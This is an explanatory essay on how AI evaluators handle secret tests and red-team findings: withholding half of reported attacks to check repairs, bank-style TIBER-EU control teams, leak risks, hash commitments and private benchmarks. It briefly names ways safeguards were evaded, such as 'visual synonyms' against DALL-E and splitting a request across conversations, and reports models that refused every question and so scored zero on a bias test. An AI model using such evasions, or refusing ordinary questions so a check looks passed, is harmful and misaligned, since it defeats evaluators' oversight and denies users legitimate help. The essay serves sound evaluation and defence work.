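A developer usually needs examples of what got past a safeguard to repair it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes what OpenAI asks its outside red-teamers to record. The red-teamers usually provide each prompt with the model's response, the type of problem, a risk rating and notes explaining the rating.

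When red-teamers testing OpenAI's DALL-E image generator found "visual synonyms" that got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures, OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI also had GPT-4 write further prompts based on the red-teamers' prompts, for use in its own automated tests.

When the developer blocks the attacks an evaluator has reported, the product becomes safer, but those attacks become less useful to the evaluator because their failure may show only that the developer has blocked them. If the developer also generates and blocks variations, similar attacks that the evaluator never disclosed may become less useful too.

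A reported attack still has some value, because if it works again on a later version, the repair has failed or the developer has accidentally undone it.

### Disclosing half of the attacks

An evaluator can check how far a repair extends by reporting only some of its attacks. Suppose it has 40 related attacks on a model's safeguards, and 60% of them work. It randomly chooses 20 to disclose and withholds the other 20. By chance, 12 in each half work. The developer repairs the model, and the evaluator runs all 40 again. These figures are invented:

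| | Attacks that work before the repair | Attacks that work after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 20 disclosed attacks | 12 (60%) | 1 (5%) |
| 20 withheld attacks | 12 (60%) | 9 (45%) |

The repair was narrow, but an evaluator that had disclosed all 40 might have seen success fall to about 5% and concluded that the developer had solved the problem.

Twenty attacks are enough to detect a gap this large. The standard error of the difference between the two halves after the repair is:

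√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 20 + 0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.12

The gap of 40 percentage points is more than three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the fall from 12 to 9 in the withheld half could easily be due to chance, so the evaluator can't tell whether the repair helped at all against undisclosed attacks.

The result also depends on how similar the attacks are. Even a narrow repair will stop withheld attacks that are slight rewordings of disclosed ones, but a good repair may still miss attacks that exploit a different weakness. An evaluator with several types of attack could withhold one type completely and disclose half the attacks of each other type. It could then test separately whether the repair covers new examples of a known type and whether it covers a new type.

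A repair can also appear to work because the model has started refusing everything. Anthropic was pleased when some of its models scored zero, meaning no bias, on a test of social bias, until a colleague asked whether the models were answering the questions, and they weren't. So the evaluator should also ask the repaired model some harmless questions on the same subject.

In split disclosure, the evaluator has already sent all 40 attacks to the model once, so a developer that logged the first test also has the withheld half. The method therefore needs either a no-logging guarantee that the evaluator trusts or a secure enclave.

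### When withholding an attack is wrong

In the example, nine of the withheld attacks still work after the repair. If the model is already on sale, criminals could discover the same attacks while the evaluator keeps them secret to protect its test.

The argument for withholding is that full disclosure can also leave users exposed. If the developer blocks all 40 attacks one by one and believes it has fixed the weakness, criminals can still use a 41st. The evaluator may get the developer to make a better repair by briefly holding some attacks back.

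Withholding attacks is easiest to justify before release, when few people can use the model and the developer can wait for the second test, and much harder to justify for a product in use. Even then, the evaluator can describe the weakness fully and withhold only some examples of it. If it tells the developer that the safeguards fail when someone splits a request across several conversations, the developer can look for a general repair. If a withheld attack exploits a weakness that the developer couldn't work out from the disclosed ones, the evaluator should disclose that attack too.

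Some weaknesses are too dangerous to keep from the developer. If an attack reliably produces usable help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the evaluator should tell the developer everything it knows, even if doing so damages its test. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known attack can help people misuse a model, which is a reason to tell only the few people at the developer who can fix the weakness.

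The evaluator has a conflict of interest, because keeping attacks secret preserves the value of its test. It could set a rule before testing starts, for example that within two weeks of the repair, it will tell the developer about every attack that still works. Someone outside the test team could decide on exceptions.

### How banks test their defenders

European banks have used a more elaborate form of staged disclosure since the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU in 2018. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), testers attack a bank's live systems as real criminals might. A small control team inside the bank knows about the test, but the staff who defend the systems, known as the blue team, don't know about it.

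The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks identified by the ECB to undergo such a test at least every three years, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). TIBER-EU is guidance on how to meet this requirement and is not itself legally binding.

A test has four main stages:

1. The bank sets up its control team, which chooses the important functions to test and sets "flags" for the attackers to capture. The contracts forbid some methods, such as threatening or bribing employees.
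2. An outside company studies who might attack the bank and how. The control team chooses at least three scenarios, and the testers turn them into a plan.
3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and update the control team at least weekly.
4. The control team tells the blue team about the test. The testers report what they did within four weeks, and the blue team then writes its own account. Both sides go through the attack step by step and discuss what else could have happened, and the bank plans its repairs.

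The control team can start fixing a critical weakness during the third stage if it keeps the test as secret as possible. It can also give the testers a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, when they get stuck. The ECB says banks gain more from a test when they give the testers more relevant information. This resembles Bucknall and colleagues' reply to Anthropic, because the testers learn more about the bank without its defenders learning anything about the test.

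Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the control team should be as small as possible. It needs people who know the bank's systems and usually includes a senior executive who can make quick decisions. Its members must hear about anything the blue team detects. If the blue team is about to shut down critical servers or has called the police, the control team's leader should pause the test and deal with the problem while revealing as little as possible.

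The control team could tip off its colleagues, so a test manager from the supervising authority oversees the test and has to approve the team's members. The authority may refuse to certify a test if the bank improperly reveals it to the blue team.

### A control team inside an AI developer

A similar team could work at an AI developer, most easily in a test of how staff respond to misuse of a released product. Suppose an evaluator opens several ordinary accounts and behaves like a gang preparing a fraud campaign. The developer's monitoring staff don't know about the test. A control team of four knows the accounts and dates: a security manager, an engineer who runs the service, a lawyer and an executive. If the monitoring staff close the accounts, the evaluator records how long they took. If they prepare to report the gang to the police, the control team steps in.

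The evaluator would learn whether the developer's staff notice an attack and act on it, which an announced test can't show. The evaluator also wouldn't have to warn the whole security team. Members of the control team should not work on training or safeguards, and they should keep the test out of shared calendars and chat channels.

The arrangement would work less well for tests of an unreleased model's abilities. Few outsiders have access to such a model, so the developer's engineers would probably recognise an evaluator's traffic. Preparing a version without safeguards may also involve the people who shouldn't know about the test.

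A bank's control team also knows far more about a test than an AI evaluator would want to tell a developer. It approves the attack plan and gets weekly progress updates, because TIBER-EU is designed to keep the test secret from the bank's defenders, not its management. The defenders learn how the attack worked once it is over, but this does little harm because the next test may be three years away and will use new scenarios based on fresh intelligence. An AI evaluator that wanted to reuse its tasks would have to keep them from the developer's control team as well, and tell it only the dates, the accounts and the safety limits.

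An AI developer's control team would also have more reason than a bank's to warn colleagues about a test. A TIBER-EU test has no pass or fail and is meant to help the bank learn, whereas AI evaluators often publish their results, which can affect a model's release.

An AI developer also usually has no supervisor who can punish a tip-off. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). A developer that can refuse a test has little to fear from a test manager who withholds a certificate. The EU may be able to change this because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, its AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Such an expert could perhaps act as test manager.

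The full procedure would also take too long for most AI tests. The ECB estimates that a TIBER-EU test lasts about 60 weeks and takes roughly 410 to 950 hours of the control team leader's time. AI evaluators often get only days with a new model. A developer could shorten the preparation by keeping a permanent control team, with contracts and emergency contacts already in place. If evaluators could start a test at any time within a year, the team wouldn't need to know the exact date until shortly beforehand.

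## Sharing methods among evaluators and checking secret tests

Other evaluators, like developers, need details of a test. They may want to repeat it, reuse it instead of building their own, or look for mistakes that the public can't see. But every organisation that receives a secret test could leak it, so the owner has to decide whom to tell and how much.

### Why evaluators share

In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, the UK and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a public set of school-level word problems. Singapore found that the model answered 89.9% correctly and the US found 96.4%, although both had put the same eight worked examples in their prompts. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software picked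 out the final answer and how much it let the model write. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The institutes could share everything because the test was public. If it had been secret, its owner would have had to hand over logs containing the questions.

GSM8K also contained faulty questions, which outsiders could find because the test was public. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites researchers who corrected the test and compared leading models on the new version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. A secret test may contain just as many mistakes, and fewer people can notice them.

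Sharing also saves work. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine government bodies tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Singapore ran the tests, and the participants translated the tasks into eight languages, including Farsi and Telugu, and had people check the results. Few institutes could have found speakers of all eight languages alone. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, but most of the others came from public collections, so the exercise shows little about how institutes would share a secret test.

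### How the risk grows with each recipient

Suppose ten organisations hold a copy of a test, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With five holders it would be about 23%, and with twenty about 64%. The 5% is invented, and the true figure probably varies a lot between organisations.

The holders are also unlikely to be independent. Their staff may share former employers, have friends at the same developers and send material to the same outside companies. If all ten holders use one annotation company, which pays people to write or grade test items, that company is an eleventh holder. If it also has a 5% chance of leaking the test, the total chance of a leak rises to about 43%.

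A leak at a shared vendor can also expose many tests at once. Suppose ten evaluators each have their own secret test and use different annotation companies, and each company again has a 5% chance of a leak. On average they lose half a test, and the chance of losing all ten is about one in ten trillion. If they all use the same company, and any leak there would expose every test, the average loss is still half a test, but the chance of losing all ten is 5%.

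Shared causes can also make the 40% figure too high. If a single vendor were the only way any of the ten holders could leak the test, the chance of a leak would be 5%. Friendships, by contrast, can cause one leak to lead to another. Someone who hears a colleague at another institute discussing a test may assume that it's no longer secret and talk about it more freely.

An owner therefore needs to know more than the number of recipients. It could ask each recipient which contractors will see the test and which developers those contractors also work for.

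### Recipients that also work for developers

Some evaluators both assess developers and help them, as Goodfire does at OpenAI. If another evaluator told Goodfire about a new way to detect deception, Goodfire's staff would find it hard to disregard when advising OpenAI. The method's owner could share it only with staff who don't advise developers, if the recipient is large enough to keep the two groups apart.

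Data suppliers can have the same conflict. Developers pay companies such as Scale AI for training examples written by experts, and Scale AI also ranks models on private tests through its SEAL leaderboards. Bansal and Maini (2025) argue in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that doing both gives a company a financial reason to design tests that suit its clients' models. They add that its tests may resemble the training data it sells, even if nobody intends this.

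Bansal and Maini also worry that the same people may write training examples and grade test answers. They simulated this with two imaginary companies, Alpha and Beta, using GPT-4o as Alpha's staff and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as Beta's. Each company answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same Mistral model on each set of answers. Both companies then compared the two models' responses to about 800 new prompts.

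Alpha preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Beta preferred that model only 39.1% of the time. On Chatbot Arena's rating scale, that model was 7 points ahead by Alpha's judgements and 81 points behind by Beta's. The gap between the judges is too large to be luck, and it arose even though neither company had given its client any test questions.

The experiment used one AI model to represent each company's whole staff. Real annotators differ from one another, so the bias could be smaller in practice. Bansal and Maini say they don't see this effect in the SEAL rankings.

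Their paper documents that Scale AI listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while evaluating their models. It also notes that developers, including those of Google's Gemma models, have trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, which shows that developers will use test-like material when they can get it. But it gives no example of a supplier passing secret test questions to a client, so that danger remains a conjecture in the paper. Maini was also affiliated with DatologyAI, a company that curates training data.

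Experts can also carry ideas from one client to another, as staff do when they change jobs. A virologist who writes test questions for an evaluator and later writes training examples for a developer's supplier may reuse the same ideas, because those are the problems she finds interesting. The evaluator could ask about such work before hiring her. It could also divide the test questions among several suppliers, which makes a small leak more likely but the loss of the whole test less likely.

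### Ways to share less

An owner can often answer another evaluator's question without handing over the whole test.

| What the owner shares | What the recipient can do | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|
| The method without the items | Judge the design and write its own version | The method |
| A random sample of items | Estimate how many items are faulty | The sample |
| A separate version of the full test for each recipient | Repeat the test and check every item | The full test, though the owner may be able to trace the leak |
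| The results of running the test on a model the recipient chooses | Compare that model with others | The results |

An evaluator that receives only the method can still make a useful check by writing its own test items. Cruz and Aji report that researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems mirroring GSM8K, and that some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on it. If a second evaluator gets a similar result with its own items, the finding probably doesn't depend on a few odd questions or a leak. If the results differ, the new items may simply be harder. Sharing only the method doesn't help when the method is the main secret, as with a new attack technique.

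A sample can reveal widespread faults but may miss rare ones. If a reviewer reads 30 randomly chosen items from a large test and finds nothing wrong, up to about 10% of the items could still be faulty, at a 95% confidence level. The reviewer should draw the sample, because the test's owner might pick the best items.

Giving each recipient a different version of a test may help its owner find out who leaked it. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a method in which a language model rewords test questions and adds a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The owner releases one version and keeps others private, then checks whether a model predicts the released wording unusually well. The rewording didn't change the ranking of the models tested. An evaluator could extend this method by checking whose version a new model predicts unusually well. But two recipients could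 spot the differences by comparing copies, and a leaker who describes a question from memory wouldn't reproduce the watermark.

The owner of a secret test reveals least if it runs the test itself. In medicine, MLCommons' MedPerf platform lets researchers evaluate models on patient data that never leaves the hospital, according to Trask and colleagues. An AI evaluator could similarly ask the test's owner to run it on a particular model and send back the score. The owner would still have to send the questions to the developer, unless the model's weights were public or the test ran in a secure enclave. An evaluator who sees only the score also can't tell whether the questions were good.

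### Fixing a secret test in advance

An evaluator that keeps its test secret could change the questions after seeing the results, for example by dropping the ones that made a favoured model look bad. It can rule this out by publishing a hash of the test before testing starts:

c = H(r ‖ test)

Here r is a long random number that the evaluator joins to the test before hashing. The evaluator publishes the hash, c, and keeps r and the test secret. Later it reveals both, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with c.

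Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines two properties it must have. It must be hiding, so that c reveals nothing about the test, and binding, so that the evaluator can't later find a different test that matches c. The random number makes the commitment hiding, because without it someone could guess the contents of a short test, hash the guess and see whether the result matched c.

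In March 2026, Cruz and Aji proposed a sealed exam for language models, modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Participants would know the rules and limits but not the problems or their type. The organisers would encrypt the questions and scoring code and publish a hash of the encrypted file. Developers would then commit to one version of each model. The organisers would test all the models with the same software, then release the questions and code so that anyone could check the results.

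Separate groups would choose the questions, run the models and write the report. Normally, people who wrote questions couldn't enter a model in the same round. If the organisers found a scoring bug, they would have to disclose it, fix it and rerun every model.

Nobody had tried the full procedure when Cruz and Aji published it. They consider results weaker when a developer provides only a connection to its model, because the organisers can't check what is running behind it. The developer also receives the questions during the test. Once everything is released afterwards, the questions can't be reused, and for security-sensitive tasks the organisers might have to delay publication or remove the working attacks.

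A hash doesn't show that the questions are good or that the organisers kept them secret. An evaluator could also prepare five tests, publish five hashes and later reveal only the test with the most convenient result. To prevent this, the evaluator should say in advance which hash belongs to which evaluation.

An evaluator that never wants to publish its whole test can use a Merkle tree, which *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes as a way to commit to a collection of training documents. For a test, the evaluator would hash each item, after adding a random number to short ones. It would then combine the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, repeating this until one hash is left, and publish that hash. To prove that an item belongs to a test of 256 items, the evaluator would reveal that item and eight hashes, but none of the other questions.

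This would make the random sample much more trustworthy. Once the evaluator had published the final hash, a reviewer could ask for items 14, 92 and 203, and the evaluator couldn't substitute better ones.

### Hashmarks

A hash can also hide the answers to a public test. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes this for subjects such as biological weapons, where a published answer key would be a guide. Experts write questions with short, exact answers and hash each answer together with its question. They send the questions and hashes to an auditor, who asks the other experts to answer the same questions and hash their answers too. The auditor keeps a question only if enough experts answer it and their hashes agree.

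The auditor then publishes the questions with the hashed answers. A developer can put the questions to its own model, hash the model's answers and count the matches. The auditor never sees the correct answers in readable form, so one fewer organisation can leak them.

The method works only if attackers can't guess the answers. Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash function and suggests settings at which one core of an ordinary processor needs about a minute per guess. A yes-or-no question would still take just two minutes to crack. If the answer is one of 10,000 common chemicals, a single core could try them all in about a week, and 100 cores in under two hours. An attacker could also have a language model rank the guesses. If the right answer were among the model's first 100, one core would find it in under two hours.

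Answers must also match character for character, so a model that gives the right chemical under a different name gets no credit for it. This rules out most red-team tests, in which evaluators judge long answers or watch what an agent does. The public questions may draw attention to dangerous subjects. Because developers run the test themselves, they can lie about the score.

The public questions are the most serious problem for an evaluator that wants to keep its test from developers, because a developer could pay experts to answer them and train on the answers. Hashmarks therefore protects dangerous knowledge from the public better than it protects a test from the company being tested.

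*CapBencher* describes another way to publish questions without giving away all the answers. The owner changes each question so that it has several correct answers, then publishes only one, chosen at random. For example, a question might ask for the sum of 3 and 5 and tell the model to add either 0 or 1. A model that can add will match the published answer only about half the time, so a score far above 50% suggests that it has learned the answer key. On 200 such questions, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a score of 65% would be unlikely to come from luck.

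### The objection that secrecy protects bad tests

Readers can't check whether a secret test is badly designed, full of errors or biased towards the evaluator's clients. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *P4Bench* that the public has to trust the organiser of a private test to validate the problems, run the evaluation, verify the answers and report the scores. For mathematics tests, they propose replacing some of this trust with zero-knowledge proofs. This suits mathematics because computers can check the answers, but no proof can establish that a staged blackmail scene in a red-team test is realistic.

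Some researchers conclude that evaluators should publish everything and deal with contamination by continually writing new tests. Publishing everything would expose errors quickly, but replacement tests take a long time to write, and some of the published tests would help criminals.

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and making its design public. One of their examples is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Another is NIST's long-running test of face recognition software, in which companies submit their programs and NIST runs them on images the companies haven't seen.

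Truong and colleagues include scoring rules in the content that evaluators should hide. They cite economic models in which people who don't know exactly how a measure works spread their effort more widely instead of chasing one number. They acknowledge that this result depends on the models' assumptions, and that openness can work better if it leads people to make real improvements.

Canada's AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to reveal more about scoring. Its proposal, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, asks them to disclose how they calculate a score, what instructions they give human graders and which AI model they use as a judge. Without these details, readers can't tell what a score means. The two positions are partly compatible, because an evaluator could publish its formula and general grading instructions but withhold the rubric for each question, which often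 contains the answer.

The Canadian proposal makes openness the default. Evaluators should say why they ran a test, how it worked, which model and settings they used, how uncertain the result is and what conflicts of interest they have. They may withhold dangerous material, attack techniques and items that developers could train on. Instead of publishing dangerous items, they can explain how they built and validated the dataset and perhaps include artificial examples.

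ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes may get sensitive details under controls, and developers may need detailed findings to repair their models. These audiences can't simply be ranked by trust, because a developer may need a successful attack that the evaluator wants to keep from everyone else, while a government institute may need the held-out test items that the evaluator most wants to keep from the developer.

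ISED also recommends withholding a large part of every test dataset, because a developer can use the published items to generate similar training data. Evaluators haven't agreed on how large the withheld part should be.

In July 2026 the network of government institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the network, including the United States, the EU and Japan. *Best Practice* accepts that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. It also advises evaluators to read a test's items themselves where possible before relying on it, and to keep full logs with the exact model version, code and settings. Those logs would let a trusted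 colleague investigate a strange result later, as the three institutes did with GSM8K.

The guide suggests using a few items for first experiments, 70–80% for finding the best prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. An evaluator could share the larger group with colleagues and keep the final items to itself. But a 200-item test would leave only about 50 items for the final score, and a score near 50% would then have a standard error of about seven percentage points. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items in each group matters more.

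These documents only partly answer the objection. A public design lets readers judge whether a test could measure what the evaluator claims, but it doesn't show whether the answer to a particular question is wrong, so someone independent still has to read the questions and answers.

They also offer less help with red-teaming, which the July guide explicitly leaves out. ISED suggests sending attack methods securely to developers or government institutes and giving the public only a general description. Readers would then depend heavily on the institutes' judgement, so the published report should name who checked the attacks and include their findings. For instance, it could state that two people from another institute read 60 of the 300 attacks, chosen at random, and thought the evaluator had wrongly counted four as successes.
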